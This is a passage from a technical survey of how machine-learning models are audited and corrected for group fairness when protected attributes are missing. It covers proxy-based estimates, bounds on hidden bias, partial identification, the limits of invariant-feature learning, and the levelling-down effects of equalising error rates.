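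A test with a real proxy gave modest results. Researchers guessed the gender of 1,885 people from two personality scores, with a 40% error rate, and used the guesses to correct a classifier that predicted drug use. For amphetamines, the gap in false positive rates fell from 10.6 to 6.5 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.5 to 7.6. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

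The company still needs each new person's true group to apply the correction. The attribute-blind mode of *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* avoids this, but it guarantees fairness only if the group predictor is multicalibrated, not just highly accurate.

### Proxies trained on where models fail

If a proxy's mistakes matter most where they overlap with the model's, it makes sense to train the proxy with that in mind. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, start from the formula for a group's error rate,

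Pr(h(x) ≠ y | z = 1) = E[z · 1(h(x) ≠ y)] / E[z],

where h is a classifier and z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The right-hand side still makes sense if a number such as 0.3 replaces z. A proxy ẑ(x) gives the correct error rate if it has the right average over the whole population and over the people h misclassifies. It can be wrong about individuals as long as the mistakes cancel out in both places. This is multiaccuracy again, applied to predictions of the group instead of the outcome. Diana and colleagues require it for every classifier in a chosen class, so that someone else can later train any of those classifiers using the proxy.

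The neighbourhood proxy for the patients fails this test. Its probabilities add up to the correct 200 members of group B, but over the 92 errors they add up to 29.6, when 52 of those errors are actually in group B. A proxy based only on neighbourhood could match both totals only by assigning a membership of 1.4 to everyone in one neighbourhood and −0.2 to everyone in the other, and Diana and colleagues' method doesn't allow negative values. Their guarantee assumes that the class they search contains a good proxy, which may not hold when the features predict group membership poorly.

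They tested linear proxies for race, age and sex on census data from New York state, with six prediction tasks. For each task, they trained a classifier to have equal error rates across the proxy groups, then measured the gap in error rates between the true groups. When predicting income with age groups, the results were nearly identical to those with true group labels. When predicting income with racial groups, accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the multiaccurate proxy than with true labels, and the gap was slightly larger. The proxy still did clearly better than a yes-or-no guess of race from logistic regression.

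Part of this advantage came from using numbers instead of yes-or-no labels, much as weighting avoids some problems of thresholding. An ordinary linear regression, with no multiaccuracy requirement, often did well too. On some tasks the multiaccurate proxy failed, and the classifier violated its fairness limits. Diana and colleagues could detect every such failure while training the proxy, but only because they had the true labels at that stage.

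### A guaranteed limit on hidden bias

Bharti and colleagues use a proxy to set an upper limit on a model's bias towards the true groups. Their approach suits a black-box client, who needs only the model's scores, a sample with outcome labels, and a yes-or-no proxy with a known error rate. Let g be 1 for members of the true group, ĝ the proxy's guess and err the share of people for whom the two differ. MSE is the model's mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)². Then

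|E[g(f − y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ(f − y)]| + min(err, √(MSE · err)).

The left-hand side is the multiaccuracy violation for the true group, which the client can't measure. The first term on the right is the violation for the proxy group, which is measurable. The two differ by at most the average of |g − ĝ| · |f − y|. The first factor is 1 where the proxy is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and the second is at most 1, so this average is at most the proxy's error rate, err. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the square root, which is smaller than err when the model's mean squared error is below err. The same extra term works for multicalibration.

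Changing the model cannot reduce err, but a correction can reduce the violation for the proxy groups. For multicalibration, Bharti and colleagues repeatedly find the combination of proxy group and score with the largest error and reset those scores to the observed outcome rate.

Guaranteed limit on the multicalibration violation for any true group, with a decision tree as the model:

| Dataset and task | Attribute removed | Before correction | After correction |
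|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome (income above $50,000) | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ACSPublicCoverage (public health insurance) | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert (fluid around the lungs, from X-rays) | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These reductions depended on starting with a poorly calibrated model. On CheXpert, a logistic regression and a neural network had limits of 0.11 and 0.12 before correction, and almost the same limits after it. On ACSIncome, much of the remaining 0.13 probably comes from the proxy. Its error rate for white women was 0.12, and that part of the limit would remain even if the model were perfectly calibrated for every proxy group.

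### What the limit allows for small groups

Multiaccuracy violations are averages over the whole population, so the average bias this limit allows within a group is the limit divided by the group's share. The proxy for Black women on ACSIncome had an error rate of 0.027. If the client has removed all measurable bias for the proxy group and the model's mean squared error is above 0.027, the limit allows the following:

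| Group's share of population | Largest possible violation | Limit from the proxy | Average bias the limit allows within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.027 | Any |

For a group that is 2% of the population, the limit is higher than the violation of a model that gives every member a score of 1 when the correct answer is 0. A proxy that never assigned anyone to the group would have an error rate of only 0.02, which is lower than 0.027. To limit the average bias in such a group to 0.1, the proxy would have to classify about 99.8% of people correctly. Likewise, an overall limit of 0.13 rules out nothing for a group that makes up less than 13% of the population, although the limit for that group may be lower.

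Proxies built from names and addresses can be much less accurate than the ones Bharti and colleagues trained. In North Carolina, where 23% of voters were Black, BIFSG wrongly predicted whether a voter was Black 13.6% of the time. If a model's mean squared error was at least 0.136, its scores could be off by 0.58 on average for Black voters even if it had no bias between the proxy groups. This is the worst case the formula permits, but a client without group labels couldn't rule it out.

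### Who still needs the true labels

Each of these arrangements requires someone to hold true group labels. For BISG, that is the census office. Bharti and colleagues assume a separate proxy developer who has features and true groups for a sample from the client's population, and who uses them to train the proxy and measure its error. In their experiments, this sample came from the same dataset as the model's data. A company that used a proxy developed elsewhere would need some true labels of its own to check whether the error rate still applied.

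In Diana and colleagues' method, the developer who trains the proxy usually needs both group labels and outcomes for the same people. Anyone with that data could query a closed model on the sample and measure the difference in its error rates between groups without a proxy. Training a proxy is worthwhile if one organisation holds the group labels and many others need to build fair models without seeing them.

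One objection to proxies is that they reveal, or wrongly assign, something that people chose not to disclose. The predictions can also draw on intimate data. One of Bharti and colleagues' proxies predicted sex from whether a person had given birth in the past year, and another predicted race from chest X-rays. The researchers reply that predictive models often already learn sensitive attributes indirectly, and that careful use of proxies can reduce the harm. They would use proxies only to assess and promote fairness, and only after discussion with policymakers and others affected.

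Predicting group membership is easier to defend for audits than for corrections. Auditors can combine the predicted probabilities into group averages and then delete them, without using them to make decisions about anyone. Corrections require predicting every new person's group and changing their score accordingly, even when the prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues note that US regulators may use predicted race to assess lenders, but that lenders may not use it to make decisions. Xin and colleagues instead suggest having a trusted third party hold the true group labels and run the evaluation without disclosing them to the company.

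## Why the same data can fit opposite conclusions about bias

An auditor who has a proxy but no group labels usually works with two datasets. One contains the model's predictions, the correct answers and the proxy, such as each person's address. The other, often a census, links the same kind of proxy to group membership. Neither contains both a person's group and whether the model was wrong about that person, so many different gaps in error rates between groups fit both datasets. Statisticians call such a gap *partially identified*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would only narrow it to a range.

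### A gap that could favour either group

Suppose an auditor has results for 200 people in two areas, and half of them belong to group G.

| | People | Members of G | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Area B | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Only 10 people in Area A are outside G, so at least 10 of the 20 errors there must be about members of G, and all 20 could be. In Area B, between 0 and 10 errors could be about members of G. G therefore has between 10 and 30 errors among its 100 members, and the remaining errors are about everyone else. G's error rate could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than everyone else's to 30 points higher.

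A proxy that assigns everyone in Area A to G, and nobody in Area B, is right for 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. The auditor still can't tell which group the model serves worse. Getting a single number takes an extra assumption about how the errors fall within each area:

| Assumption | Error rate, G | Error rate, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall outside G wherever possible | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
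| The groups have equally many errors | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Errors are unrelated to group within each area | 19% | 11% | +8 |
| Each group has the same error rate in both areas | 21.25% | 8.75% | +12.5 |
| Errors fall in G wherever possible | 30% | 0% | +30 |

The third row is the weighting estimate from the previous section. The fourth assumption was true in the example of patients in two neighbourhoods, where weighting greatly underestimated the gap. An auditor with only these records can't check either assumption.

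For those patients, the full range runs from 11.5 points in group B's favour to 46 points against it. Ignoring the neighbourhoods would give the same range, because either group is large enough in each neighbourhood to account for all the errors there.

Equalising error rates between proxy groups doesn't guarantee equal error rates between the true groups. If a correction left 15 errors in each area, the gap between the areas would be zero, but G could have anywhere from 5 to 25 of the 30 errors, so the true gap could be up to 20 points in either direction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that scores can similarly be statistically independent of the best guess of a person's group and still depend on the true group.

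### The exact limits

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, give general formulas for these ranges. Let e(z) be the share of people with proxy value z whom the model misclassifies, and q(z) the share who belong to G. Then G's error rate lies between

E[max(0, e(z) + q(z) − 1)] / P(G) and E[min(e(z), q(z))] / P(G),

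where E is the average over everyone and P(G) is G's share of the population. In the example, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.2 for Area A, and 0 and 0.1 for Area B. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.15, and dividing by 0.5 gives 10% and 30%. The largest possible gap combines G's upper limit with the other group's lower limit, and the smallest does the reverse. Kallus and colleagues state the formulas for approval rates, but they apply equally to errors. The limits are exact, since every gap between them fits the data and no gap outside them does.

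True positive rates are harder to pin down because the number of ill people in each group is also unknown. If a group could have between D_min and D_max detected cases and between M_min and M_max missed ones, its lowest possible rate is D_min / (D_min + M_max) and its highest possible rate is D_max / (D_max + M_min). With no proxy data, the patient classifier could have missed anywhere from none to all of the ill people in group B.

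The data alone determine a single value for the bias only if almost every proxy value reveals with certainty either the person's group or both the classifier's prediction and the correct answer. A proxy that predicts group membership poorly can therefore still help if it predicts those two outcomes well.

Auditors can also narrow the range by adding assumptions. The assumption behind weighting reduces it to a single value, but Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for proxies as crude as surname and location. They propose a milder one, that group shares change smoothly. For example, among approved applicants, the share who are Black should be similar at incomes of $50,000 and $51,000. Auditors can't confirm this from the two datasets, but they can rule out a version so strict that no possible population satisfies it.

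### How wide the ranges are in practice

Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both as proxies for race to calculate ranges for 14,903 applications from the US mortgage records described in the previous section. Every range for the gap in approval rates between one racial group and the rest contained the true value, but all were fairly wide and none ruled out zero. Sampling error added little to their width, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed them. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them either. With income alone and the smoothness assumption, white applicants appeared to have either a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one.

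Much better proxies gave more definite answers in a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The model predicted which of 4,891 patients needed more than 35 mg a week. Kallus and colleagues compared its true positive rate, the share of patients needing a high dose whom it correctly identified, across racial groups. Their proxy for race was a set of genetic variants strongly related to both race and the correct dose. The range of possible gaps was enough to show that the rate was lower for Asian patients than for all other patients. When they added current medications to the proxy, they could also show that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the rest. Even then, they could not tell whether it was higher for Black or white patients.

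A range can therefore prove that a gap exists, but few companies have genetic data on their customers. Xin and colleagues suggest partial identification as an alternative to relying on predicted race in insurance audits. Insurers with only names and addresses would probably get ranges more like those for the mortgages.

The middle of the range may be a poor estimate for any one audit. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar estimate in 25,000 simulated audits, each with two yes-or-no features and one protected attribute. They listed thousands of populations that fitted the available data and calculated the difference in approval rates in each. The true difference always lay within the resulting range. The average over the listed populations was almost unbiased across all the audits, but its errors in individual audits had a standard deviation of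 about 15 percentage points. The lack of bias also depends on how the simulation randomly drew its populations, so an auditor can infer little from it about any particular bank.

### Two worlds with identical data

Repairing a model without group labels runs into a similar problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) considers data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or years. Some features are invariant, meaning that their relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment. Others are spurious, meaning that this relationship varies. A model that has to work in new environments should keep the invariant features and discard the spurious ones. The question is whether an algorithm can tell them apart when nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

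Their example uses coloured images of handwritten digits. Shape (X₁), colour (X₂) and label (Y) each take two values, and two environments contribute equally many images. In the mixed data, the features match the label this often:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. At least two different worlds could have produced these data:

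| | Shape right, environment 1 | Shape right, environment 2 | Colour right, environment 1 | Colour right, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| World 2 | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In World 1, shape is invariant and colour is spurious, while in World 2 the roles are reversed. Both worlds give the same mixture, since 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and the other three shares follow in the same way. An algorithm that is given only the mixture must make the same choice in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

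Theorem 1 generalises the example. Suppose invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s generate a mixed distribution P(X, Y), with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. Then there are other sets, X_v′ and X_s′, that generate the same distribution with suitable noise, and X_v′ contains some of the original spurious features.

Lin and colleagues also trained networks on both versions of the digits and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier works best in every environment. EIIL first infers the environments from the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model.

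Test accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Given the environments | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which was given the environments, did well in both worlds. EIIL assumes that the first model relied on the wrong feature. Here that model relied mostly on colour, which was the more accurate feature in both worlds, so EIIL discarded colour both times. Just Train Twice and similar methods make much the same assumption when they treat a model's mistakes as a sign of group membership.

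Even when a biased model's mistakes do reveal a spurious feature, splitting the examples by those mistakes may not be enough to remove the bias. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a theoretical case with two spurious features, one stronger than the other. In that case, the split exposes only the stronger feature, and the corrected classifier still uses the weaker one. This helps explain why inferred groups work so well on the Waterbirds dataset, where the background is a single, dominant cue.

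### Extra information that makes repair possible

Lin and colleagues show that environment labels aren't strictly necessary if each example comes with some other information, Z, such as when or where someone collected it. Their method searches for a way of dividing the examples by Z that makes the model's features look as unstable as possible. It then penalises the model for any advantage that a separate classifier for each part would have over a shared one. Under some technical assumptions, this identifies the invariant features if two conditions hold:

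- Once the invariant features are known, Z says nothing more about the outcome: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every division ρ.
- For each spurious feature, some division by Z changes its relationship with the outcome: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some C > 0.

H is the expected loss of the best possible classifier. In the digits example, Z could be a record of each image's environment that is wrong a quarter of the time. In World 1, colour would then predict the label correctly for 82.5% of the images marked "1" and 87.5% of those marked "2", while shape would do so for 75% of both. With enough images, this pattern is sufficient to show that colour is the spurious feature.

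Both conditions are also necessary for the method to work. The first requires Z to contain information beyond the features and outcomes the algorithm already has. If the algorithm could compute Z freely from those, it could put each outcome in its own environment.

In a test on CelebA, classifiers were trained to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious cue. Ordinary training gave 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. Lin and colleagues' method gave the same accuracy with one extra recorded attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, including age, blond hair and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% using recorded gender. Some of the seven attributes are related to gender, so they probably acted partly as proxies for it.

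*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) objects that such information is often unavailable and that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions. It instead assumes that every spurious feature varies between environments, and that the invariant and spurious features are never equally informative about the outcome. The paper presents the second assumption as resolving the digits example, but both worlds satisfy it as written, because colour is more accurate than shape in every environment of both. Telling the worlds apart still requires knowing whether the invariant feature is the more or the less informative one. The proposed method assumes this knowledge indirectly, by using an assistant model that is supposed to pick up the spurious feature.

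### When even complete labels are not enough

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, assume that the environment of every example is known and ask what else is necessary. In their main model, the data are normally distributed and the spurious features in environment e equal μₑY plus noise, where μₑ is a list of numbers, one for each feature. The invariant features are identifiable, apart from rare coincidences, if the matrix

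F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

has full rank. This means that the environments must differ in as many independent directions as there are spurious features. Meeting this condition with m spurious features takes at least m + 1 environments, so two demographic groups would be enough for only one spurious feature. (The condition is sufficient but not always necessary.) If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough, even with complete labels.

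The amount of variation matters too. Zhou and colleagues define a separation γ, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature among examples with the same invariant features. If the environments differ by a comparable amount in every direction, the sample needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k the number of invariant ones and m now the number of environments. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the sample. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

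There may also be a computational barrier. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate amount of data. If a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. This is a worst-case result. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search.

Their benchmark results are weaker evidence for the importance of diversity. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 82% to 90% in the setting they call more diverse. But they created that setting by weakening the spurious correlation, which made the task easier for every method. Accuracy for ordinary training rose even more, from 76% to 89%.

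### Why blind correction can still work

The impossibility results are consistent with the successes of Multiaccuracy Boost and similar methods. These methods correct errors that are visible in the inputs, which takes only features and outcome labels for the same people. The impossibility results show that these data are not enough to determine how the errors are divided between groups, or which features would remain reliable in a new environment.

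The digits example illustrates the difference if its two environments represent two demographic groups. Suppose the original model relies on shape, and a blind correction makes it rely on colour instead. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, and both groups benefit in both worlds. However, the correction creates a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups in World 1, where there was none, and closes a 10-point gap in World 2, even though the company's data would be identical in both worlds.

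With group labels, the company could tell which situation it is in. Without them, it can still use a proxy with a known error rate to compute the upper limit on bias that Bharti and colleagues derived.

Partial identification can also give an upper bound on each group's error rate. In the two-area example, suppose a correction removes 10 of the 20 errors in Area A and changes nothing else. The highest possible error rate for either group falls from 30% to 20%. But all 10 people who benefit could be members of G, or none of them could be, so the gap might have moved by 10 points in either direction. The gap now lies between 20 points in G's favour and 20 points against it.

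## Error gaps that remain after correction

A blind correction can leave an error gap for several reasons, which need different remedies. More audit data help when a group is too rare in the sample, but not when the inputs can't distinguish the groups, one group's outcomes are harder to predict, or the outcome labels are biased.

### Group information missing from the inputs

Suppose everyone in groups A and B has the same recorded inputs. Group A is 80% of the population, and 70% of its members have the outcome, compared with 30% of group B. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to give everyone the same score, and the best single score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Rounding this score to 1 predicts the outcome for everyone, which is wrong for 30% of group A and 70% of group B.

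An auditor without group labels would find nothing to correct, because the scores are 0.08 too low in group A and 0.32 too high in group B, and these residuals cancel out over the population. A larger audit set would only make the estimate of the population average, 0.62, more precise. With group labels, the company could score group A at 0.7 and group B at 0.3, and the error rate would be 30% in both.

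Without the sensitive attributes, the company can only move errors from one group to the other. If it predicts that a random share p of people will have the outcome, the error rate is 0.7 − 0.4p in group A and 0.3 + 0.4p in group B. These rates always add up to 100%, so at least one group has an error rate of 50% or more. Deciding by coin toss makes the rates equal but raises the overall error from 38% to 50%.

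The original classifier already satisfies equalized odds because it flags everyone in both groups. A company that checked only equalized odds would miss the 40-point error gap.

Even when groups have different inputs, imprecise measurements can leave error gaps between them. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's data can produce unequal losses if the groups differ in their averages, spread or size. Noise flattens the line that a linear model fits, which pulls predictions towards the population average. Suppose the true values average 10 in a group with 80% of the people and 5 in the other group, so the overall average is 9. If noise halves the slope, the average prediction is 9.5 for the larger group, which is 0.5 too low, and 7 for the smaller group, which is 2 too high. A model with group labels could remove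 both errors by fitting a separate average for each group.

### Outcomes that are harder to predict for one group

Some gaps would remain even if the model knew everyone's group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error rate into three parts:

- *noise*, the errors that even the best possible classifier would make with the available inputs;
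- *bias*, the further error from a model that systematically differs from that classifier;
- *variance*, the further error that depends on which people happened to be in the training sample.

The error gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. Blind correction mostly reduces bias, and more data reduces variance, but neither reduces noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, their error rates can be equal only if the company measures something new or accepts more error than the best classifier would make. In the calibrated version of the patient example, noise accounts for the whole gap if the scores already use all the available information.

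It is hard to tell how much of an error gap is noise, as estimates from the Adult income data show. Chen and colleagues used the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier to estimate noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another standard method gave at most 4% for men, which contradicts the first estimate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers often can't estimate noise or bias directly, because both are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is unknown.

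Chen and colleagues also trained random forests on growing samples and extrapolated the results to unlimited data. With the available data, the model missed 38.8% of high-income men and 44.8% of high-income women, a gap of 6 percentage points. They projected that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 7.8 points higher for men than for women, and they projected a gap of about 8 points. These projected gaps could still include some bias, since a random forest may never match the best classifier, even with unlimited data.

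New variables can reduce noise, and error patterns can suggest which ones to collect. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-income women but only 15.7% of high-income men. The rates were much closer in other occupations, at 54.3% and 46.1%, so Chen and colleagues suggest recording managerial jobs in more detail. They make a similar suggestion for a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, where error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. They found both problems by comparing groups, which a company without group labels couldn't do.

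Some large gaps have causes other than noise. When Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Their projections suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the difference.

### Outcome labels that are themselves biased

If the outcome label understates one group's needs, a correction will make the scores match the understatement.

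*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented racial bias in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was meant to identify people with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. The study compared the algorithm's scores with later costs and illnesses for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

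| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted cost nearly correctly for both groups. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because of barriers to care and lower trust in doctors. Even an auditor who knew everyone's race would find Black patients' scores at most 3% or 4% too low when using cost as the outcome label.

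A better label made much more difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, again without race. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group (the top 3%) were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients: its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

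Even a customer with only black-box access could replace a flawed outcome label, because it chooses the labels for its own audit set. It could audit a vendor's cost-based health scores against counts of chronic conditions, without any group labels. The new label could also be flawed, because a count of diagnosed conditions will miss some illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

### Groups with too few cases to audit

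A pattern can be real and visible in the inputs but appear in too few people for an auditor to trust it. The table shows what to expect if the model is wrong about 26% of the group, for random samples of the sizes Kim and colleagues used in their smallest face audit and their income audit.

| Group's share of population | Members among 855 people | Errors among them | Members among 3,017 people | Errors among them |
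|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 171 | 44 | 603 | 157 |
| 5% | 43 | 11 | 151 | 39 |
| 2% | 17 | 4 | 60 | 16 |
| 1% | 9 | 2 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

Four errors among 17 people would be strong evidence if the company had decided in advance to check that group. With an error rate of 5%, a group of 17 would have four or more errors less than 1% of the time. But a blind auditor doesn't know which group to check. If it examines 1,000 subgroups of 17 people that all have the ordinary 5% error rate, on average about nine will have four or more errors by chance. The group with the real problem would be hard to distinguish from these.

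Correction also leaves fewer errors to guide further correction. The original model probably misclassified about 27 of the roughly 130 Black women in the LFW+a audit set. After correction, about 11 errors would remain among 6,263 people, and a further round would have to find a pattern in those.

Even complete group labels don't solve this problem. In the census data that Tomar used, race and sex define 18 possible subgroups, but on average only 12.2 of them had at least 25 people in the test data, the study's minimum for reporting an error rate.

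### Errors too complex for the auditor

Even with enough data, the auditor may fail to find a pattern because the search is too difficult. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which checking one attribute at a time reveals nothing. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts only the Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

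If a model's errors followed this pattern, a linear auditor would find no violation, even with race and gender among its inputs. A decision tree with two levels of splits could represent the pattern, but the usual fitting procedure might miss it too, because it chooses one split at a time and the first brings no improvement.

With only a few features, an auditor could check every combination. But with 60 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose which features a group's members must share, so computing time, rather than sample size, keeps the auditor from checking them all.

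Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing has no general shortcut by showing that it is equivalent to a problem called *weak agnostic learning*. The learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels better than a coin toss, with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ can be smaller than ε but is still positive. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to be perfect.

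Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 of 1,000 healthy people. It flags 140 of the 200 people in one group (70%) and 360 of the other 800 (45%). A rule that predicts the classifier will flag everyone in the group and clear everyone else is right for 140 + 440 = 580 people, or 58%. A group with an unusual false positive rate therefore provides a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin toss. Conversely, a rule that beats a coin toss identifies a group with an unusual false positive rate, either the people it predicts are flagged or the people it predicts are cleared.

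An efficient auditor could therefore also solve learning problems. For any such problem with equal numbers of each label, someone could present the labels as a classifier's decisions and use the auditor to find a group that the classifier treats differently. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no efficient algorithm can always solve these problems, even for simple rules such as "has features 3, 8 and 20" or "has a weighted total above a threshold". Under standard assumptions, auditing for groups defined by such rules is just as hard in the worst case.

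Worst cases may be rare in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes the problem as hard in the worst case but manageable with standard machine-learning methods. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a large class of groups. Their auditor could see the protected attributes, whereas a blind auditor must do the same kind of search using features that may describe the affected group less simply. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses mistakes too complicated for its auditor, although their experiments suggested that many real errors are simple enough to find.

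### Why equalising errors often means levelling down

A company could respond to any of these remaining gaps by requiring equal error rates. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why this tends to make the better-served group worse off. Requiring equal detection rates doesn't determine what the rate should be, since flagging everyone would meet the requirement, and so would flagging nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate option. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of them. The most accurate solution is therefore to flag more of the uncertain cases in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served group.

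One example is a cancer screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Flagging more of the Black patients whose cases are uncertain finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the system can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On the Adult data, equalising detection rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Fairness reports often give only the difference between the groups, so a reader can't see that one group is worse off than before.

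An equalising method has less predictable results when the classifier can't infer who belongs to which group. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it may raise or lower performance for everyone. They cite *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), which found that most fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed the gap in detection rates while lowering the average rate in every group. They think the models had probably just become worse in general, because none of the methods measured error rates on held-out data.

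Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers, and leave better-served groups alone. This is closer to the aim of multiaccuracy, although checking the standard still requires group labels. Meeting it can also produce many false alarms when outcomes are noisy. In the calibrated patient example, detecting more than 64% of the ill patients in group B would mean flagging people with a score of 0.30, and 70% of those extra flags would be false alarms.

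### An audit with the group labels removed

The 2026 version of Tomar's audit study tested several fairness methods with progressively fewer group labels. It used US census data for four tasks: predicting income, employment, public health insurance and whether someone had recently moved. The methods had the race and sex of 100%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the people. Each setting had 560 runs, with different training and test data and random seeds.

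Two of the methods use group labels to adjust the training data. Reweighing changes how much each example counts, and the other method blends examples. Without group labels, both produced exactly the same results as ordinary training in all 560 runs, because there were no groups to weight or blend. A third method, which blends examples from different states and years, doesn't need group labels. Averaged over all settings, it raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but slightly widened the equalized-odds gap between subgroups defined by race and sex.

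Only the equalized-odds method narrowed this gap substantially, by 8.7 points on average, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off subgroup.

Average change compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

| Task | Equalized-odds gap | Overall accuracy | Worst-subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −4.9 | −9.2 | −8.5 |
| Income | −13.6 | −9.5 | −13.2 |
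| Recent move | −4.6 | −22.8 | −21.2 |
| Public health insurance | −11.7 | −11.6 | −10.2 |

Tomar concludes that the method worked by levelling down. But the accuracy figures overstate the damage, because the method maximised *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on people with the outcome and on people without it. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup. The losses behind the averages also varied by task, and in income prediction the worst-off subgroup lost more than the population did. The worst-off subgroup often changed after correction, so similar losses in the two columns don't mean that the same people were affected equally.

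The study hid group labels only from the methods, and Tomar used the true labels to evaluate the results and choose between methods. The missing labels were simulated, and none of the methods audited residuals for multiaccuracy. The results therefore show how methods designed to use group labels behave without them, but not how Multiaccuracy Boost or MCGrad would perform on the same tasks.

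## What a small sample with group labels changes

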